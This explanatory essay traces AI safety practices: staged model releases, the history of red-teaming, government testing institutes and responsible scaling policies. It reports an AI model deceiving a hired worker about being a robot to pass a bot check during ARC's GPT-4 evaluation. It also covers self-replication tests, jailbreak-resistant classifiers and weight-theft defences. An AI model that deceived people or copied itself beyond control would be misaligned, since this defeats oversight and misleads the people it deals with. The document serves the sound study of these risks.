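Google had reasons for caution that were unrelated to OpenAI. Four years earlier, Twitter users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and Microsoft had withdrawn it and apologised. Large companies also have lawyers, press officers and internal reviews of research papers. In July 2019, Facebook withheld the code for its poker-playing program, Pluribus, because people could use it to cheat online, a concern that had nothing to do with human extinction.

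But Google announced Meena 11 months after GPT-2, so its caution may not have been independent of OpenAI's. Cameron believed that OpenAI had drawn so much attention to the risks that companies could no longer present a new model as pure good news. Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter language model in early 2020, which he also attributed to concern about text generation. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI had invited researchers and managers to a dinner about publishing risky work. One leader of a large industry lab left intending to look into adding a check for malicious uses to the lab's review process.

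If Google would have withheld Meena anyway, OpenAI brought forward the practice of openly holding back a language model by about a year. If Google was partly following OpenAI, the practice came more than a year early, but probably not much more, because embarrassing chatbots would soon have given every large company a reason to be careful. But companies worried about embarrassment would have been less likely to look for political manipulation, or to treat a fairly weak model as practice for a dangerous one.

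### Restricted access in 2026

Releasing a model in increasing sizes did not catch on. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them. Meta later shared the weights of its Llama models. By 2024, Jack Clark, who had explained the GPT-2 decision to Congress, had doubts of his own. In a retrospective quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he reflected that someone can be right about a future event and still get the timing wrong. By then, training a model of GPT-2's quality cost about $20. A longer extract in *GPT2 five years on* shows that Clark had become wary of licences and other strong rules based on confident predictions of risk. He still backed one proposal from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

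Anthropic, which Clark had co-founded after leaving OpenAI, restricted access to a much more capable model in April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, for defensive security work, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

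It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into working attacks. In a test on Firefox, it produced 181, whereas its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

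These figures come from Anthropic, which could gain from the publicity. But maintainers of other software had noticed a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said AI-generated security reports had suddenly gone from obvious rubbish to something real. The Decoder quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who thought calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build excitement, but expected the caution was justified this time.

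The case for restriction was much better than it had been for GPT-2. Anthropic could name specific flaws, and the first people to get access included those who could repair them, which makes the release closer to ordinary security disclosure than to OpenAI's experiment. Anthropic also meant the restriction to be temporary. It planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering similar abilities widely. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic later launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that limits what people can do with it. These levels of access differ by who the user is and what the model will do for them, which makes them much closer to the GPT-3 interface than to the versions of GPT-2.

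Journalists have linked Anthropic's decision to the one in 2019. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes Anthropic's approach as coming from OpenAI's early playbook. The Decoder treats GPT-2 as the precedent, but it quotes nobody at Anthropic saying so. The best evidence of a connection comes from Clark's newsletter. A day before Anthropic announced the restrictions, he wrote that attackers can easily use AI that finds flaws for defenders, which is almost exactly the example in the 2018 report on malicious use.

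That connection shows that the idea of staged release survived, but not that Anthropic needed it. A company with no such history would still have had strong reasons to keep a tool like Mythos Preview from the public at first, because its own customers ran the vulnerable software and a serious attack could have brought lawsuits and government intervention. The security flaws would have been reason enough for a restriction, though GPT-2 probably made it easier for staff to propose one.

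## Where the red-teaming of AI models came from

To hold back a dangerous model, a lab first has to learn that it is dangerous. OpenAI studied GPT-2's risks mostly after announcing the model. In August 2022, OpenAI began asking outside experts to look for harmful abilities in GPT-4, seven months before the public could use it.

AI labs use the term "red-teaming" for two different activities. In one, testers try to get a model to produce offensive or false output, or to reveal private information, so that the developer can fix the model. In the other, they test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or could operate outside human control. Several groups came up with the first activity without help from early safety researchers, who have a much stronger claim to having originated the second.

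### War games, tiger teams and fooled classifiers

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming to the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran military simulations for the US government. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was using "red team" by the 1960s for the people who modelled Soviet behaviour. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans.

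Computer security took up the idea early. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" that tried to break into its Multics operating system. The CyberWire, a security news site, describes his 1972 report as the basis of all penetration testing since. A penetration tester looks for flaws in a system, while a red team starts from a particular adversary and works out what they would try.

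Machine-learning researchers developed their own version of red-teaming. In 2013 a group from Google and several universities showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Their paper was about how neural networks work, not AI catastrophe. Two of the group, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, helped found OpenAI two years later. By 2017 other researchers were fooling programs that handled text, including Google's filter for toxic comments.

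Many of these inputs were gibberish that no ordinary user would type. In 2019 researchers at Facebook came closer to real use by asking crowd workers to write offensive messages that a filter would miss. The researchers retrained the filter on those messages and repeated the process. Two years later they collected about 5,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive.

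Facebook tested for offensive output without having an early safety team, which is good evidence that this testing would have developed without one. Companies already had a reason to do it after Microsoft's experience with its chatbot Tay.

### Microsoft's team and a report from 2020

Microsoft set up a dedicated AI Red Team in 2018, according to its guidance for other companies. Microsoft (2025) and the team's founder give the same date, the latter in a column for SC Media where he treats AI red-teaming as another name for research on adversarial examples. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams* adds that the company traces its red-teaming back more than two decades. All of these dates come from Microsoft or its staff, but the team seems to have grown out of the company's security work, with no sign of influence from DeepMind or OpenAI.

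Policy staff who worried about AI risk were also considering red-teaming. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* listed it among the ideas that AI developers might borrow from computer security. Miles Brundage of OpenAI was the first author of both that paper and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which discussed red-teaming at more length. Jack Clark was one of the many co-authors of the 2020 paper.

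Brundage and his co-authors observed that developers often fail to foresee how a system could go wrong or how someone might misuse it. People who didn't build the system may find it easier to think like an attacker. They recommended that every organisation developing AI run red-team exercises and share its tools and best practices. They also proposed a community of professional red-teamers from different organisations, which would give smaller developers access to expertise they couldn't otherwise afford.

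The report says that a growing number of industry labs already had red teams, so it doesn't support a claim that OpenAI's staff originated the practice. It cites a Microsoft document on threats to machine-learning systems as an example of an early effort. The policy staff added the proposal that all labs use red teams and share what they learned, to try to turn a habit of some security departments into a norm.

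### One model questions another

At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the search for a chatbot's failures. They had one copy of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, write questions and a second copy, set up as the chatbot, answer them. A smaller model trained on Facebook's 2021 conversations judged whether each answer was offensive.

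The first half-million questions drew 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. If that rate applied independently to every question, someone who asked 20 of them would have a 53% chance of getting at least one offensive answer. Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writer for each failure it found. The share of offensive answers rose to over 40%, but more than three-quarters of the questions now contained the same word. A developer therefore has to choose between finding many kinds of failure and finding one kind very reliably.

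The same half-million questions also led the chatbot to reveal private or copyrighted text. In 1,709 answers it repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data, and in 821 of those the passage had appeared in the data only once. In a separate test, 3,206 of 100,000 answers contained a phone number. Some numbers belonged to real people, and others were helplines that the chatbot gave out in the wrong context.

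Automation found what people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make an answer offensive, 37 did not appear in Facebook's data. Still, Perez and colleagues warned that a red team has to anticipate every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Geoffrey Irving, an early safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, supervised the study by Perez and colleagues. But the harms it tested for, including insults, prejudice and leaked phone numbers, would worry any company selling a chatbot, and the paper opens with the example of Tay. Irving may well have got DeepMind to automate this testing sooner than it otherwise would have, but nothing in the choice of harms suggests that a product team would have tested for different ones.

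### Thirty-nine thousand attempts at Anthropic

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, much as in the 2017 work on human preferences. After the conversation, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (a failure) to 4 (a clear success).

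Anthropic had built four types of assistant, each in three sizes: 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The workers didn't know which of the 12 they had.

| Type of assistant | Safety measure | Harder to attack when larger? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | None | No |
| Prompted | Shown 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | No |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies, of which workers saw the two with the best harmlessness scores | No, but already hard to attack when small |
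| RLHF | Trained to earn a good harmlessness score | Yes |

The last row is the study's best-known result because it suggests that RLHF becomes more effective as models grow. The evidence is weaker than it looks, since the trend appears in the harmlessness score, which the RLHF assistants had been trained to maximise. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size for any type of model in the workers' own ratings of success. Rejection sampling did well on both measures, but mostly because those assistants gave evasive answers.

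People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 conversations. Ganguli and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

The workers focused on discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and dishonest but non-violent behaviour. Some asked about explosives or illegal drugs, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations for such subjects. They had worked out their methods in isolation, so they also asked other labs to help settle basic questions, such as who should do the testing and what counts as success. This request followed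 up on one that Clark, the last author, had signed two years earlier.

### What the experts asked GPT-4

OpenAI had already used specialists to test DALL·E 2, its image generator, in early 2022. For GPT-4 it used a wider range of experts. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists experts in fairness, misinformation, law, education, healthcare, alignment, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological and nuclear risk. In the report, OpenAI thanks 41 testers by name, including Paul Röttger, who studies hate speech detection, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with human extinction. OpenAI took its definition of red-teaming word for word from the 2020 report on trustworthy development.

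The testers looked for problems in early versions of the model, and OpenAI retrained it or added safeguards after each round. An early version produced hate speech and advice on self-harm that the released version usually refused to give. Facebook, DeepMind and Anthropic had already done this kind of testing, but OpenAI's testers were better qualified.

Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines to see whether the model gave an advantage to someone seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the model would be most useful to people with no scientific training. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, longer ones contained more mistakes, and the testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances.

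OpenAI described these results in general terms and gave few numbers, so they are better evidence of what the company worried about than of how dangerous GPT-4 was. The testers judged what the model could do but didn't estimate how likely anyone was to use it to build a weapon. OpenAI noted that an attacker would also need materials and equipment that are hard to get.

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded after leaving the company. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, is now a separate organisation named METR. Elizabeth Barnes, who led the team, had also worked at OpenAI and helped write the 2020 report.

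ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. It wanted to know whether this system, running on a rented server with a little money, could without help earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. ARC broke this down into smaller tasks, such as installing a language model on a new server or hiring people online for small jobs. It concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself.

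In one task the model hired a worker to complete a test that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Newspapers presented this as a machine spontaneously deciding to deceive someone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that ARC's full account shows heavy human support throughout. The model did write the lie, but it couldn't have carried out a long plan alone, because it made things up and lost track of what it was doing.

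ARC's result had serious limits. ARC never saw the final model and couldn't train GPT-4 further for the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but it released the model anyway.

Later tests used a similar approach. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 attempts at tasks involving autonomous replication, and none in 10 attempts at machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. The first result is fairly informative, because a model that succeeded 3% of the time would fail all 100 independent attempts only about 5% of the time. Ten failures are much weaker evidence, since a model that succeeded 25% of the time would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

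### Were the dangerous-capability tests new?

OpenAI said in a footnote that it used "red teaming" differently from people in cybersecurity, and that it was working on clearer terms, partly to avoid giving false assurance. A conventional red team attacks a system to see whether an intruder could get in, whereas ARC and the weapons experts were testing whether the system itself could do harm or help someone else do it.

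*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) nevertheless argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. Security teams have adapted to earlier changes in software, and they could adapt to this one. This is convincing for tests of hacking ability. OpenAI contracted outside security experts to test whether GPT-4 could find and exploit software flaws. They found that it could explain some flaws but was poor at writing working attacks. Any security firm would have thought of that test once a model could write code. But even this paper concedes that AI systems fail in new ways, and that security teams need to learn from the people who already test AI systems.

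Governments provide better precedents for the weapons tests. In 1964 the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. Three years later they had a credible design. The experiment tested how far non-experts could get with public sources, and OpenAI's testers were asking much the same question about a chatbot.

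In 2021, before OpenAI recruited its experts, a Swiss federal laboratory for protection against unconventional weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, to consider how others might misuse its AI drug-discovery software. The company found that the software could propose thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours, and published a warning in March 2022.

Safety researchers took up an existing idea, testing whether information or software helps people make weapons. They can claim to have brought it into the labs that build general-purpose models, and to have done so before a release. Biodefence officials would probably have asked the same questions within a year or two of ChatGPT becoming famous, but about models already on sale.

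ARC's test has no comparable precedent. Security researchers had studied self-copying programs since the 1980s, but a computer worm copies itself because somebody wrote instructions telling it to. In 2022 no customer, regulator or army was asking whether a chatbot could work out how to earn money and make itself harder to stop. Safety researchers had been asking about such behaviour since DeepMind's papers on off switches and gridworlds in 2016 and 2017. OpenAI justified the test with the same reasoning, citing work suggesting that power and resources are useful for almost any goal.

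Without these researchers, labs would probably have started testing for autonomy two or three years later, around 2025, when they began selling agents that carry out long tasks on computers. Even then, a company might have tested only whether its agents finished their work, and not whether they could escape control.

### The White House and a hackers' convention

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would red-team new models before release. Amazon and Meta signed although neither had an early safety team. Eight more companies joined in September.

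Companies agreed to both kinds of testing. They would look for bias and discrimination, and also for models' ability to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to hack, and to copy themselves. The last item is very close to what ARC had tested, and it appeared in a White House document only four months after OpenAI described that test. Even a company with no interest in runaway AI had now publicly committed to check for it, or at least to explain why it hadn't.

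The commitment was voluntary, and it applied only to models more powerful than any then available. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful systems to share their red-team results with the government. As *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, the government has since rescinded the order.

The public tried the older kind of testing in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people spent up to 50 minutes each trying to make language models fail. Eight developers supplied models, the White House supported the event, and the participants produced more than 17,000 conversations. Most of the challenges concerned false, biased or private output. The organisers could not reasonably have asked thousands of members of the public to look for help with biological weapons, so the event did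 more to spread the term "red-teaming" and the older kind of testing than to spread testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Government testers

Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Irving, who had supervised DeepMind's red-teaming study, became the institute's chief scientist. It tests what a model can do and how well the developer's safeguards prevent misuse. In 2026 it was still testing models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off to see what the model itself could do.

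In December 2025 the institute reported that leading models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The success rate on simplified tasks related to self-replication had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%. ARC first ran this kind of test on GPT-4 and found it ineffective, but that finding no longer holds for leading models.

The institute also measured how long its experts took to find a general way around a model's safeguards. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

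The US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also focuses on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the centre could test the models without the company's help. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Both governments mostly depend on labs for access to unreleased models.

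Testing can itself cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a lab now has to contain the model it is testing as well as measure it. The results have also become more important because some of the labs' safeguards now depend on them.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

A lab's claim that it has red-teamed a model can be vague. "Red-Teaming for Generative AI" proposes that testers first state what they are testing, which adversary they assume, which weakness they are looking for and what would count as success. Ganguli and colleagues had found that even success was hard to define. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside companies, describes the boundaries between red-teaming, algorithmic auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred.

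"AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem" objects that companies have commercial motives for red-teaming. The first company to make its AI dependable could capture the market, and red-teaming also reassures governments and investors. A company can provide some of that reassurance with an exercise that finds little, especially if it picks the testers and keeps the results to itself.

The people who do the testing are also unrepresentative. OpenAI admitted that its experts tended to have higher education and ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that its selection process probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worry about. About four in five of the Anthropic crowd workers who answered a survey described themselves as white. Anthropic let the workers decide what was harmful, so their views directly shaped the assistant's training.

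Labs can reasonably reply that few people can judge whether an answer about pathogens is accurate, so a representative sample of the public would be little use for testing this, and that publishing the questions and answers in full could help an attacker. It is also normal for a young practice to lack standards. Penetration testing seems to have had no written method until Anderson's 1972 report. Anthropic published its instructions, statistics and nearly 39,000 red-teaming attempts so that others could improve on them, even though the data could also help someone train a more harmful model.

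These replies work better for dangerous capabilities than for everyday harms. Secrecy about weapons is no reason to keep the public out of decisions about insults, bias or political content, and DEF CON showed that thousands of people are willing to help look for these problems. Even for weapons, only the test questions and the model's answers need to stay secret. A government could still publicly set a limit on how much help a model may give, and let cleared testers check whether a model exceeds it.

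## Scaling policies: commitments tied to dangerous capabilities

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers checked whether the model could help with weapons or copy itself to new servers. OpenAI had made no public promise about what it would do if the model could do either. In a scaling policy, a lab makes that promise in advance and often agrees to hold a model back until the required safeguards are ready.

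Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's best-known promise, which was to pause if safeguards fell behind. By then California, New York and the European Union had passed laws that require similar documents.

### How a scaling policy works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, when METR still had the name ARC Evals. In METR's scheme, a lab takes five steps:

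1. It names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, meaning the test results that would make it treat a model as having that capability.
3. It tests its models often enough to catch the capability early.
4. It lists the safeguards that a model past the threshold needs.
5. It decides what to do if those safeguards are missing, which may mean pausing development.

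METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a lab was keeping its commitments, and it wanted labs not to change their policies hurriedly or in secret.

A model that could help make biological weapons needs two kinds of safeguard, because a customer might misuse it and a thief might steal its weights. METR thought a lab shouldn't deploy such a model, even to its own staff, if it can't prevent misuse. If the lab can't prevent theft, METR thought it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that capability until its security improves.

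The timing of tests matters because a model can gain abilities during training. Anthropic's first policy required it to test a model each time the model's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, grew fourfold. Anthropic also wanted the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous capability. A model just below that warning level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a third below the danger point.

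This commitment turned out to be too precise. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could make such predictions with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Labs would stop development if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue otherwise. METR admitted that this would work only if the tests were accurate, and that the science of testing was very new.

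### Claude Opus 4 and the third safety level

Anthropic (2023) wrote its policy to prevent catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
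| ASL-2 | Gives some dangerous information, too unreliably to be much use | Refusal training, rules for users, model cards, basic security |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of autonomy | Strong misuse prevention, expert red-teaming, security against criminals and other non-state thieves |
| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

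Anthropic first used ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The relevant capability was helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had originally chosen to measure the added risk against search engines and textbooks rather than rival chatbots. Using chatbots as the baseline would have let each company excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's.

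Anthropic's tests did not settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), TIME reported that evaluators thought the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 with its previous model but could not for Opus 4. Its policy also covered models that it couldn't show to be well below the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards without deciding whether Opus 4 needed them. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2.

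To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. It also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and used similar attacks to retrain them. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably extract long chains of weapons advice, and did not try to stop every narrower trick. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set a higher standard in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where he said that an ASL-3 model must never give out such advice, even to world experts working with AI engineers.

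To prevent theft of model weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. Most were standard, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, but it also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief copying a gigabyte per second needs about 33 minutes to take them all. At ten megabytes per second, the theft takes more than two days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

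Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 if these safeguards had not been ready. It announced them on May 22, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. He thought stopping skilled employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available. This defence of the new standard is reasonable, but a threshold only weakly constrains a company that can relax the required safeguards the week before they apply.

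Anthropic also only partly kept its promise to define ASL-4 first. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue on LessWrong, one participant called this part of the policy an IOU on its most crucial decisions. The other put the chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and reasonably specific safeguards within two years at about 60%, if no model reached ASL-3 first. In March 2025 Anthropic added thresholds above ASL-3, including one for help to state weapons programmes. But according to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

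### Who designed the first policy

METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of scaling policies, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. In its first policy, Anthropic names Christiano and thanks ARC Evals for substantial advice. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Amodei said the idea came from Christiano's organisation. Amodei devised the safety levels himself, wrote several drafts from scratch, and spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months.

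Christiano and Amodei had both worked on safety at OpenAI by 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board that year. The policy is therefore directly linked to early safety researchers. The documents date from the time, so the evidence for this link doesn't depend on anyone's later memory.

Anthropic based its levels on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. Unlike biologists, who can study the organisms that belong at the highest level, Anthropic had to write rules for models that nobody had built, which it compared to building an aeroplane while flying it.

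Politicians took up the phrase "responsible scaling" almost immediately. By late September 2023, METR could cite its use by a California state senator and by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary. Some people who worried about AI risk disliked the phrase for that reason. A participant in the LessWrong dialogue objected that it assumes a lab can scale responsibly, and preferred "conditional pause commitments". The other participant agreed, but noted that this name leaves out the safeguards. Another critic feared that officials would think the labs had the problem under control, when nobody yet knew how to write the most important tests. A month after publishing its post, METR edited it to clarify that it did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation.

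### OpenAI, DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards in place, a model had to rate medium or lower for OpenAI to release it, and high or lower for OpenAI to keep developing it. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

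Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for OpenAI and DeepMind adopting similar policies. Anthropic's policy did come first, but the three labs also had a common influence. Karnofsky has said that he and METR developed the idea in 2023 and pitched it, and METR was advising several parties. OpenAI or DeepMind might have adopted a version within a year even if Anthropic had not gone first.

The practice then spread to companies with no connection to the early safety teams. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Samsung and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By March 2026, Williams and Freund had counted 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic.

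OpenAI first applied its highest threshold on September 1, 2026, when it designated GPT-6 Astra a Critical model, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It had by then reduced its levels to two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in this area in February 2026, as a precaution.

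OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full abilities. The Critical rating determined who could use the model and for what, but did not prevent its release. OpenAI decides for itself whether such restrictions are strong enough.

### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky has written the most detailed account of how a scaling policy affected a company, but he is far from neutral. He helped invent these policies, led the rewrite of Anthropic's, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He published the account in February 2026 while defending the rewrite, so he had reason to dwell on the old version's faults, but also to show that his idea had achieved something.

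Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without the policy or something very like it. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to build them into the product and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Most of these people had other priorities, but the policy made clear that the company's leaders wanted the work done, and it gave one officer the job of following up. He is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

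The effects on security were more mixed. Staff worked harder to protect model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave. Karnofsky thinks this may have drawn attention away from dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

He also describes pressure to conclude that models were safe. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to protect the model from state-backed hackers. He thought Anthropic could do this only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down almost as much. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure himself.

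On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its scaling policy removed the threshold for this capability.

Anthropic had a similar problem with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results were unlikely to persuade them.

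### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place | No such promise |
| Security against state-level thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
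| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds, starting with automating an entry-level researcher's job | One threshold: two years of progress in a single year |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed |
| Reports | Mainly on individual models | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |
| Future plans | Outlines of higher safety levels | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

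Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to try to match any rival whose safeguards were more effective, if the cost was comparable. It had revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One revision clarified that Anthropic could still choose to pause. Another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company and has no financial stake in it, request outside review of the risk reports.

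Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one of the roadmap's goals in October, almost three months early. It had promised to develop a way of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Karnofsky mainly argues that if Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would carry on. He thinks some of them would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A pause might persuade governments if Anthropic had convincing evidence of danger, but he expects a long period in which it can prove neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Pausing then would make the company look alarmist. He also thinks no frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy, so it is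 better to admit this in advance.

He adds that people misunderstood the original promise, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding. But their reading was natural, since Anthropic committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. That version made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

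Williams and Freund accept much of Karnofsky's reasoning and came to like the rewrite more as they studied it. They still think the rewrite makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators, while releasing a model after publishing a report that admits to high risk will probably attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

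They suggest promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They also point out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

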